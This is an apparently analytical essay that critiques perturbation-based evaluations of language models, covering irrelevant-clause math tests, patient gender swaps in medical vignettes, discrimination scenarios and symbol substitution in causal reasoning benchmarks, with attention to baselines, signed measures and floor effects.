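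The added clause is also a compound treatment, because it makes the problem longer, brings in a new number and often starts with a word like "but" that signals importance. Baseline perturbations, which are edits meant to leave the meaning unchanged, would provide a comparison. One could add a clause of equal length with no number in it, and another with a number that plainly belongs to something else. Ivanova and colleagues suggest another control, telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant.

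### Newer models

The models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the rerun used new clauses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each of 1,000 ordinary variants, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. It rejected, for example, a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which almost anyone would read as changing the score.

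The full set of clauses again produced a drop much like the original one. On the 117 accepted items, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none differed significantly from zero. The post concludes that the models had reasonably treated the extra information as relevant.

The result casts serious doubt on GSM-NoOp as evidence of poor reasoning, although it can't show how many of Apple's own clauses were ambiguous. The accepted set has only 117 items. If the clause changed the outcome on 5% of them, the standard error would be about 2 points, and a measured drop of 2 points would be compatible with a true drop of 6, which is still far below 30. The audit is a bigger worry, because an AI judge inclined to use a clause in the calculation will probably call it ambiguous. The filter may therefore remove the very clauses that mislead language models, including some that people would easily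 ignore. Two AI auditors agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32). One kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, though the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human judges who had not seen the models' answers would make a better filter.

Experiments by Chatziveroglou and colleagues in 2025 also suggest that the content of the added text matters more than its presence. They added related but unneeded details to GSM8K problems, such as that a woman who eats omelettes is a fitness enthusiast. GPT-4o's score did not fall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview each lost 3.6 points, and the small Llama 3.2 3B lost 19.6. Each experiment used 56 problems, so 3.6 points is two problems. The edits also differed between models, because each model wrote its own, and the printed example ends with an instruction about which quantities to consider, which is closer to a hint than a distraction.

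Another condition filled up to 90% of the model's context window with encyclopaedia pages, financial statements and news articles. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points and o1-preview lost 3.6. The prompt described this material as potentially useful context, so the experiment combines the effects of irrelevant text, great length and a misleading recommendation.

Changing only the numbers had little effect on the strongest models' scores even in 2024. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points and o1-mini gained 1.5. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. When scores are near 100%, researchers also can't tell whether one kind of edit is harder than another.

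Larger edits still lower the scores of 2025 models. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites GSM8K problems, changing their content as well, and filters the results at several levels of strictness. With no filter, accuracy fell by 1.1% for Grok 3, which was not significant, by 1.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and by 2.8% for GPT-4.1. At the strictest setting, the three lost between 12% and 14%. The drop for a single model can therefore vary about tenfold depending on how the variants are made, and problems with new content may simply be harder. GSM1k, a fresh set of problems in the same style, tests more directly whether leaked test questions inflated the original GSM8K scores.

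## Swapping a patient's gender in medical questions

If a model changes its diagnosis after a researcher turns a male patient into a female one, the cause may be the patient's gender or simply the fact that the text was edited. *Compared to What?*, a paper by researchers from Northeastern University, Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI, compares gender swaps with a baseline perturbation. The experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and left out questions where gender matters clinically. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when the patient's gender changed and on 14.1% when GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence.

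The two rates correspond to 137 and 130 questions, and the researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.27 for the difference. That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 3 percentage points for the extra flips due to gender. The data are therefore compatible with no extra effect or with one that changes the diagnosis for nearly 30 of the 919 patients. A larger, 70-billion-parameter version flipped less often, on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The difference for that model was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

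### One change, many wordings

A vignette (a short case description) can use the word "female", pronouns, a name or an abbreviation such as "28F" to indicate that the patient is female. Each choice also changes which words appear near each other and how common the phrasing is.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem. Hernán and VanderWeele (2011), in *Compound Treatments and Transportability of Causal Inference*, discuss treatments such as preventing obesity, which people can carry out in many ways. Diet, exercise and surgery may lower weight by the same amount but affect health differently. The effect of "preventing obesity" therefore depends on the mix of methods in the population and may not carry over to a population with a different mix.

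The problem disappears if the version makes no difference, a condition that VanderWeele called treatment variation irrelevance. Let $Y_i(a,k)$ be the model's answer to question $i$ when the patient has gender $a$ and the text expresses this with wording $k$. The condition is

$$Y_i(a,k) = Y_i(a,k') \quad \text{for all wordings } k, k' \text{ of the same gender } a.$$

Answers flipped at a rate of 14.1% even though the rewording left the patient's gender unchanged, which is evidence against this condition. Some of those flips may be random variation between runs, which the MedQA comparison does not separate out. The same problem affects any experiment that edits a prompt, including those that insert hints.

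*Compared to What?* takes three possible remedies from VanderWeele and Hernán's later work. A researcher can define the treatment so narrowly that only one version remains, vary the wording and show that the effect stays the same, or settle for an average effect over many versions. The paper uses the third and checks whether that average is larger than the effect of rewording alone.

### What a reader infers from the patient's gender

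Survey researchers have found a second problem, which rewording does not address. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses studies that describe an imaginary country and vary whether the text calls it a democracy. People who read that the country is a democracy also form different beliefs about where it is. An experiment's conditions are information equivalent if readers in each condition hold the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. Otherwise, the measured effect of democracy includes the effects of other beliefs that differ between conditions. Adding details to the description reduced differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others.

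A patient's gender also gives the model information about things the vignette leaves out. Coronary disease is less common in middle-aged women than in men of the same age, so a model that reads about a woman with chest pain may lower its estimate of a heart attack. Rewording "somewhat intense" as "fairly intense" prompts no such inference. A gender effect that exceeds the paraphrase effect could therefore reflect knowledge about disease rates, a stereotype, or both. Both count toward the total effect of the edit, but the inference from disease rates is a confound when testing whether a model treats equally ill women worse.

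### A paraphrase of the same length

The size of an edit also matters. When GPT-5.2 reworded 5% of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice about managing at home in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when GPT-5.2 reworded 60% of the tokens. An edit's effect would therefore look too small if the paraphrase it was compared with changed much more text, as it could for a one-word gender swap, and too large if the paraphrase changed much less.

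The researchers therefore matched the two edits in size. For each targeted edit, they calculated the share of tokens changed by counting the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced and dividing by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. In one 58-token message, a 28-year-old woman asks about arms that hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and the matched paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" in "somewhat intense".

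For each question, let $x_i$ be the original text, $x_i^g$ the version with the other gender and $x_i^p$ the paraphrase. The test works with the difference

$$D_i = d(x_i, x_i^g) - d(x_i, x_i^p),$$

where $d$ is some measure of how far the model's answers to two texts are apart. A mean of $D_i$ clearly above zero indicates that the gender edit changes answers more than rewording does.

With the flip rate, $d$ is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. The alternative is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the edit and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

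$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the divergence is 0.021, but the change is not counted in the flip rate because the most likely answer is still "yes". If the probability falls from 55% to 45%, the most likely answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.007.

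In simulations where the researchers set the true effect, tests based on divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed. When there was no true effect, the tests raised false alarms 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%. Computing divergence requires the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not release.

### Flips in both directions

The flip rate and the divergence measure how much the answers change, but not whether the change favours men or women.

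A small example shows how this can hide a bias. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether a patient needs a clinic visit. On 70 of them it always gives the same answer, and on the other 30 it answers "yes" half the time. Two runs on identical text will differ on about 15 questions. Now suppose that describing the patient as a woman lowers the chance of "yes" on those 30 questions from 50% to 30%. The chance of a flip on each is

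$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5,$$

the same as before. The flip rate is still 15%, but about 10.5 of the flips now go from "yes" to "no" and only 4.5 the other way. The female patients get six fewer recommendations per 100, and a comparison of flip rates would find no difference at all.

Counting flips can also suggest a gender bias where there is none. Suppose the original patients are 80 men and 20 women, the model recommends a visit for all of them, and any edit turns 10% of these recommendations into refusals, perhaps because edited text reads less naturally. Swapping every patient's gender then produces 8 refusals for patients changed to women and 2 for patients changed to men. The edit lowers the recommendation rate by 10 percentage points in both directions, but the counts look like a four-to-one bias against women because the original sample had four times as many men.

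A signed regression deals with both cases if the directions are balanced. It sets

$$\Delta_i = \beta s_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of an answer, $s_i$ is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. An effect of editing as such moves $\Delta_i$ the same way whichever gender the person ends up with, so with equal numbers in each direction it cancels out of $\beta$. With 80 men and 20 women it would not, because the equation has no constant term to absorb it.

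### Checks on effects of known size

To check that the paraphrase comparison could detect an effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 100 vignettes and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer on 87% of the vignettes and the larger on 96%, far above the paraphrase rates. As a negative control, they asked the same question but made the patient one year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

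The positive control is easy to detect. A test that detects a flip rate of 87% could still miss one 3 points above the baseline, and the disputed effects are that small.

A harder check used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. The researchers selected equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, with 4,472 biographies in the larger of two subsets, and asked two Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. Changing the gender in a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A shift of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

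The models' decisions were seldom close, though. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed an answer, and the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points above the paraphrase rate. The bias is statistically beyond doubt but almost never changes the answer on this task. It could matter more on a task with closer decisions.

### MedPerturb: 5 of 120 tests

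The re-analysis mainly examined a claim in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) that changes in gender and style affect models more than they affect clinicians. Llama-3-8B edited the cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedging (the "uncertain" style), or adding exclamations and words such as "really" (the "colourful" style). Four models and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, then answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed a resource such as a lab test or referral. No student saw two versions of the same case.

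To measure stability, Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, which is high when the answer to one version of a case tells you a lot about the answer to the other. For yes-or-no answers it is

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\log_2\frac{p_{ab}}{p_a\,p_b},$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the share of cases with answer $a$ on the original and $b$ on the variant, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the overall shares of each answer. The students had higher values on nearly every comparison, which the researchers took to mean that their decisions were more stable.

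However, mutual information also depends on how often each answer occurs. Suppose a model recommends self-care for 10% of patients and never changes an answer. Its mutual information is 0.47 bits. A clinician who recommends self-care for half the patients and changes one answer in ten, evenly in both directions, scores higher, at 0.53 bits, despite being less stable. The actual results are close to this example. The models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended resources, while the students recommended self-care far more often. Some of the reported gap between models and clinicians could therefore come from these lopsided answers.

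The study's second experiment used vignettes that GPT-4 had turned into conversations or summaries, and a different measure, the share of recommendations that changed. In this experiment, the students appeared less stable than the models. A respondent who gives nearly the same answer to every question scores low on both measures, but a low score indicates instability on the first measure and stability on the second.

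*Compared to What?* repeated the gender and style comparisons on 100 vignettes with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Of the 120 tests (four edits, three questions, five measures and two models), 5 were significant after a correction for multiple testing. All five were for the colourful edit on the 8B model, where it flipped 17 percentage points more self-care answers than its paraphrase did. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model, even when the baseline was a fixed, irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment.

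The 120 tests apply five measures to the same 24 comparisons, so they are not independent. Two of the 24 comparisons showed an effect by at least one measure. Each comparison used 100 vignettes, so the tests would almost certainly have missed a gender effect that changed two or three extra answers. The re-analysis left out the medical students. It also applied only unsigned measures to the gender swaps, so it could have missed a consistent shift against women.

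A further experiment measured random variation by drawing ten answers to every prompt. On the larger model, the gender swap changed answers more than repeated sampling did for two of the three questions. So the swap affected that model, but the paraphrase test could not distinguish its effect from that of ordinary rewording. Across all edits, 14 of the 24 comparisons exceeded sampling noise, and only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The researchers point out that the two tests use different statistics, so the paraphrase baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

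### DiscrimEval: 0 of 14 contrasts

The difference between signed and unsigned measures matters most for DiscrimEval, a discrimination test from the AI company Anthropic. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. "Yes" is always the favourable answer. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts, and recorded the log-odds that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes".

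They estimated the effects with a mixed model, the kind of regression that Długosz and colleagues later used for the mathematics templates. Each estimate, called a discrimination score, is the average shift in the log-odds of a "yes" relative to a white 60-year-old man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompts conveyed race and gender only through names.

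*Compared to What?* reran the scenarios on the two Llama models with 14 contrasts, each changing one attribute of the white 60-year-old man. The raw effects resembled those in Claude 2.0. In the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, and naming any of the other three racial groups raised them by 0.69 to 0.89. But on all five measures, none of the 14 contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase of matching length.

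This result does not show that the racial effects are only noise from wording. Suppose that changing the race adds 1 to the log-odds in all 70 scenarios, while the paraphrase adds 1 in 35 of them and subtracts 1 in the other 35. The two edits move the answers equally far, so a test that ignores the direction of the shifts would find little or no difference between them. But the average shift is 1 for race and 0 for the paraphrase. A discrimination score measures that average shift, and the re-analysis did not test whether it was larger for race than for the paraphrases. The researchers say that their result does not contradict the original finding because it concerns different models. An equally good reason is that the two analyses have different estimands.

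Tamkin and colleagues also had their own answer to the wording problem. They rewrote the scenarios in several styles, including first-person accounts, formal bullet points and lists of pros and cons, and found similar patterns throughout. This is the second remedy from epidemiology, showing that an effect is stable across versions. It is good evidence that the result does not depend on one way of describing the decision, though it does not show why the model responds to race. (Experiments on hiring with realistic context test whether such effects also occur outside short hypothetical prompts.)

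### Separating the name from the gender

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, used far more cases and reported the direction of the flips. They built vignettes from emergency department records at a Boston hospital and asked five models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each vignette combined a real age, complaint and vital signs with an invented first name. For 9,346 of the vignettes, they made a counterpart with the other gender and a new name typical of the same racial group.

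The study has no paraphrase baseline, but Young and Matthews measured noise directly for one model. Gemini 3 Flash rated 499 vignettes twice at temperature zero and gave a different rating on 2 of them (0.4%). The "blind" condition, which the paper presents as a way to reduce bias, provides a second noise measure for all five models. In this condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both members of each pair. The clinical details already matched, so the two blinded texts should be identical, and any flips between them should be noise.

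| Model | Flip rate, gender and name swapped (%) | Flip rate, both versions blinded (%) | Ratio of flips against women to flips against men | Net share of pairs against women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 | 4.8 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 | 63.5 | 0.92 | −1.8 |

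A flip counts against women if the female version gets the less urgent rating. The last column is the share of pairs that flipped against women minus the share that flipped against men, calculated from the flip rate and the ratio.

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every flip rate exceeds a 5% threshold they had set in advance. This is doubtful for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, because the blinded column shows that they changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when the text was unchanged. The comparison is imperfect, since a vignette without an age may be harder to rate and so produce more noise. For Gemini, the blinded rate of 0.5% is close to the 0.4% from the direct retest, and the flip rate after the gender swap is far higher than both.

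DeepSeek is a real case of the hidden bias in the 100-question example. Its flip rate is 12.0% with the genders swapped and 11.9% with identical texts, so an unsigned test would detect no gender effect. But about 766 of its flips went against the female version and 356 against the male, a split that random variation would practically never produce. Among chest pain cases, the split was 91 to 10. Nemotron flipped nearly four times as often as DeepSeek, but its net effect was less than half as large and in the opposite direction.

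To separate the effects of gender and name, Young and Matthews made two further sets of variants for Gemini and DeepSeek, one with only the gender changed and one with a different name of the same gender. For DeepSeek, the ratio was 1.57 when only the gender changed, 1.02 when only the name changed, and 2.15 when both changed. The gender label alone therefore produced a bias against women, and a matching name seems to have strengthened it. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because changing the gender without the name creates unusual patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

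For Gemini, the ratio was 1.00 when only the gender changed, and the bias appeared only when the name changed too. Young and Matthews describe this as the opposite mechanism. But the Gemini variants ran on a different hosting service from the main experiment, and the original vignettes do not appear to have been fully rerun there. On the new service, the flip rates were all between 18.0% and 19.2%, whether the researchers changed the gender, changed the name or removed both. Changing both on the first service had produced a rate of only 11.7%. A difference between the services is a simple explanation for the uniformly high rates, and it could also have moved the ratio closer to 1. The DeepSeek variants all ran on one service, so they don't have this problem.

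The paper also attributes some of DeepSeek's bias to the patient's age. Removing the name and gender but keeping the age left a ratio of 1.25, while removing all three gave 1.00. But the 1.25 comes from comparing a stripped vignette with the full original, and the 1.00 from comparing two stripped vignettes with each other. Two identical texts should give a ratio near 1 whatever causes the bias, so the difference between the ratios is little evidence about the effect of age.

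### Paraphrases that change the meaning

The paraphrase test assumes that rewording a question doesn't change its correct answer. In a medical text, a small change of wording can make a symptom seem milder or a patient less reliable. *Compared to What?* acknowledges this and notes that it makes the test conservative, because the effect of the gender edit must exceed a baseline that includes some real changes of meaning.

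In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.2 had to paraphrase a message about sneezing to match the length of its colourful version, which was almost four times as long as the original. The paraphrase adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asks whether to treat it as urgent, neither of which the patient had said. This is less of a problem for gender edits, which are short, and 98% of their paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target length. For long edits, only about a fifth did, and the rest were all too short. That makes the style edits look stronger relative to their baseline, so the one positive finding in the MedPerturb re-analysis needs some caution.

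Even with perfect paraphrases, equal flip rates would not show that the flips have the same cause. It helps to know whether the two edits flip the same questions. The paper does not report this overlap for MedQA, but its p-value implies that roughly 70 of the 919 questions flipped under both edits, compared with about 19 if the two sets of flips were unrelated. Evidently, many different edits can change the model's answers to a certain group of questions. This supports the paper's view that general instability explains much of the 14.9%. It does not show whether gender shifts those unstable answers in a consistent direction, and multiple-choice diagnoses have no natural order that would define one.

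### Whether gender can change alone

Some scholars reject the idea of changing only a person's gender or race. In the 1986 paper that set out Rubin's model of potential outcomes, Holland held that an attribute such as sex cannot be a cause in his sense, because nobody could assign a different sex to the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. She argues that race cannot be switched while a person's circumstances stay fixed, because those circumstances and their social meaning are part of what race is. On her view, a comparison that holds them all constant would leave out much of what makes unequal treatment discriminatory.

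A common reply is that these experiments change what the decision-maker perceives. A researcher can replace "28F" with "28M" and record the model's response without altering any patient's gender, and the effect of that edit is well defined. This reply works for claims about the edit, but less well for the broader claim that a model would treat a man and a woman alike if they were otherwise the same, because someone must first decide which other features have to match. In the emergency vignettes, DeepSeek's ratio was either 1.57 or 2.15, depending on whether the name was changed along with the gender. Both figures are effects of gender under some definition, and more data would not settle which definition is right.

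## Replacing familiar words with symbols in causal reasoning questions

A language model can answer a question about smoking and cancer by using the figures in the question or by relying on its training text, which often states that smoking causes cancer. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tried to distinguish the two by replacing the familiar words with symbols. "Smoking" becomes X1, "cancer" becomes X2, and the figures stay the same. Thirteen of the 14 models they tested lost accuracy on the main set of questions. Yu and Zhou conclude that current models show little evidence of causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. They infer how the models reach their answers from the models' scores, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did for school mathematics and Długosz and colleagues did in their failure profiles of individual models.

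### Turning "smoking" into X1

Most of the experiment uses CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program generates each question from a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), a set of probabilities and a list of English names for the variables. One question is whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring, given the probability of it ringing for people who drink coffee and for people who don't. The correct answer follows from the graph and the probabilities, whatever the variables are called.

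The edit swaps the names for placeholders, numbered in order of appearance. Yu and Zhou intend it to preserve the graph, the probabilities, the query and the correct answer. Write $q$ for the original question and $T(q)$ for the edited one. A solver $R$ that uses only the graph, the probabilities and the query must give

$$R(q) = R(T(q)) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

If a model's answer changes, the model is not this kind of solver, at least on that question. Yu and Zhou go further and interpret a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model had relied on what it remembers about the familiar words.

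CLadder's questions have three levels, from Judea Pearl's classification of causal questions. Observational questions ask how often things occur together, interventional questions ask what would happen if someone changed something, and counterfactual questions ask how a particular case would have turned out under different circumstances. Yu and Zhou drew 500 questions from each level. They also used CRASS, which has 274 four-option questions about imagined situations, and 1,000 e-CARE questions, each asking for the more plausible of two everyday causes or effects. CRASS and e-CARE have no graphs or probabilities, so a program replaced every noun instead.

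### Results by question type and model

The five smaller models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, had these average accuracies on CLadder, in per cent:

| Level | Question type | Questions | Familiar words | Symbols | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Overall probability of an outcome | 260 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Observational | Correlation | 211 | 50.5 | 51.2 | −0.7 |
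| Observational | Explaining away (one cause makes another less likely) | 29 | 54.5 | 58.6 | −4.1 |
| Interventional | Average effect of a treatment | 222 | 72.0 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| Interventional | Backdoor adjustment (which variables to control for) | 252 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 4.8 |
| Interventional | Collider bias (a false link from selecting on a shared effect) | 26 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 7.7 |
| Counterfactual | Outcome under fixed rules | 176 | 60.6 | 57.7 | 2.8 |
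| Counterfactual | Effect on those treated | 171 | 54.2 | 52.0 | 2.1 |
| Counterfactual | Indirect effect | 100 | 52.2 | 49.0 | 3.2 |
| Counterfactual | Direct effect | 53 | 54.3 | 51.3 | 3.0 |

Rounding explains the small mismatches in the last column. Across each whole level, the drop was 7.6 points on interventional questions, 2.7 on counterfactual ones and −0.4 on observational ones. Yu and Zhou give a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.8 points for the interventional drop. The interval reflects only the variation between the five models, which all answered the same 500 questions, so it is too narrow for a claim about CLadder questions in general.

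Nine larger models took the interventional questions, CRASS and e-CARE:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | CLadder interventional, words | CLadder interventional, symbols | Drop | CRASS drop | e-CARE drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 58.4 | 51.2 | 7.2 | 34.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 10.1 |
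| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 8.6 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 70.6 | 60.8 | 9.8 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 68.2 | 63.0 | 5.2 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 | 63.8 | 57.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 | 59.8 | 54.0 | 5.8 | 22.3 | 16.3 |
| Hermes-3-405B | 405 | 66.0 | 66.8 | −0.8 | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 65.0 | 54.8 | 10.2 | 32.1 | 16.5 |
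| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 685 | 59.6 | 51.2 | 8.4 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 | 60.6 | 50.8 | 9.8 | 37.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | about 1,000 | 63.8 | 58.8 | 5.0 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to every question on CRASS and e-CARE, so its zeros mean nothing, and Yu and Zhou leave them out of their averages. The study includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Size made little difference to the points lost on CLadder, where the smaller models lost 7.6 on average and the larger ones 6.7. On e-CARE the larger models lost more points (18.1 against 11.1), but they started further above guessing, and both groups lost about three-fifths of their margin over it. The larger models lost a smaller share of that margin than the smaller ones on CLadder (47% against 64%) and on CRASS (44% against 54%). Yu and Zhou are right that scale did not remove the effect, but whether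 scale reduced it depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the margin over guessing.

### When there is no accuracy to lose

Yu and Zhou argue that the lack of a drop in accuracy on observational questions rules out the explanation that symbols make every question harder. But the smaller models averaged 50.8% on the original observational questions, and guessing gives about 50%. A model that guesses when it sees familiar words will usually guess when it sees symbols too, so its accuracy has almost no room to fall (a floor effect). Accuracy can still fall well below 50% if a model becomes systematically wrong, as when Qwen2.5-14B fell from 53.6% to 39.7% on the backdoor questions. But if a model keeps guessing, the lack of a drop doesn't show how much harder the symbols made the question.

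The same problem affects the comparison between interventional and counterfactual questions. The average margin over guessing fell from 11.8 to 4.2 points on interventional questions, a loss of about 64%, and from 6.0 to 3.4 on counterfactual questions, a loss of about 45%. These percentage losses are much closer together than the absolute losses of 7.6 and 2.7 points. Differences in starting margin don't explain everything, since the counterfactual questions with fixed rules began at 60.6% and lost only about a quarter of their margin, while the treatment-effect questions lost half.

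The check on nonsense words is also limited by a floor effect. Some CLadder questions use made-up words as variable names. If symbols do harm only by removing familiar meanings, replacing made-up words with symbols should change nothing. On interventional questions of this kind, the average drop in accuracy was almost exactly zero, but the models had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every original question, Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance.

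The average hides a large change in one model's answers. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" to 83% of the nonsense-word questions, but to only 58% after symbols replaced those words. At least a quarter of its answers must therefore have changed, although its accuracy moved by only 0.2 points. The symbols strongly affected this model's answers even though the words they replaced had no meaning. A flip rate for each model would have shown this directly.

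The low scores on nonsense words support Yu and Zhou's view better than the absence of a drop does. The same models averaged 61.8% on interventional questions with familiar words. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison isn't paired, but it suggests that familiar words help.

Yu and Zhou also point to differences between topics. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 points on questions about smoking, but rose by 8.8 points on questions about water. They label the five topics with the largest drops "high-prior", meaning that people hold strong beliefs about cause and effect in those areas. But the five include candles and penguins, where such beliefs seem less likely. The label would be more convincing if people had rated the topics before anyone saw the results.

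Their analysis of confidence is even weaker. Models lost more confidence on questions where the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one than on questions they still got right. Random disruption could also produce this difference, although Yu and Zhou argue that it would have lowered confidence evenly. An answer flips only if its probability crosses 50%, and most flips caused by small random changes end just past that threshold, where confidence is low.

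### Whether the edited question still has the same answer

The equation for the ideal solver assumes that the edit preserves the question. Two of the three examples in the paper's appendix break this assumption. One original question asks whether taking all the assigned drugs will increase the chance of freckles. In the edited version, X3 stands for freckles, but the question asks about the chance of X2, which stands for "treatment". In the other example, the coffee question, the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the figures still describe people who "drink coffee", while the question asks whether "X2 coffee" makes X1 more likely to ring.

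Yu and Zhou chose these examples because the model lost the most confidence on them, so they may be unusually bad. But in their formal definition, the benchmark's generator writes the question with new names, while the procedure they describe replaces matching words in the finished text. Only checking a random sample would show how much of the 7.6-point drop comes from questions that the program garbled. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some ungrammatical phrases and argue that the nonsense-word check and the differences between question types rule them out as the main cause, but both arguments depend on comparisons with scores near the floor.

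The problem is more basic for CRASS and e-CARE, because replacing nouns can remove information needed to answer the question. For example, "Someone left ice in a warm room. Did the ice turn into water or stone?" would become "X1 left X2 in a warm X3. Did X2 turn into X4 or X5?", which no amount of causal reasoning could answer. A CLadder question includes the figures needed to answer it, but a commonsense question relies on the reader's knowledge of things like ice and rooms, and the edit removes the words that identify them. So the drops of 20 to 38 points on CRASS mainly measure how much the questions depend on their nouns. The larger models still got 62.0% right on CRASS without nouns, far above the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because the verbs and adjectives often reveal the answer.

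Yu and Zhou found that models' answers changed from right to wrong more often when more of a question's nouns were replaced with symbols. On e-CARE, 21% of the models' answers changed this way for questions with at most two replaced nouns, compared with 37% for questions with eight or more. This result is equally consistent with models relying on familiar words and with the replacements making questions impossible to answer. Testing people on the edited questions would show which ones they can still answer.

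### Answers without written steps

The nine larger models were instructed to output only the answer, so their results show how they perform when they cannot write out intermediate steps. People who had to answer a probability question immediately, without paper, would probably also do worse with X1 and X2 than with coffee and alarms.

Yu and Zhou did try having the five smaller models write out their reasoning in steps. With a four-step prompt from CLadder's creators, 15% to 70% of replies had no usable answer, depending on the model. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, so many may have been cut off before reaching a conclusion. A stricter five-step template reduced the average drop in accuracy from 7.0 to 3.8 points, mostly by lowering accuracy on the original questions.

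Putting five solved examples before each question, with no written reasoning, cut the average drop to 1.4 points. For most models, the drop again shrank because scores on the familiar versions fell. But Qwen2.5-14B's score on the symbol versions rose from 55.4% to 72.2%, above the 64.0% it got on the familiar versions without examples. All the solved examples used ordinary words, so they did not show the model how to handle the symbols. Its 55.4% score without examples clearly understated what it could do.

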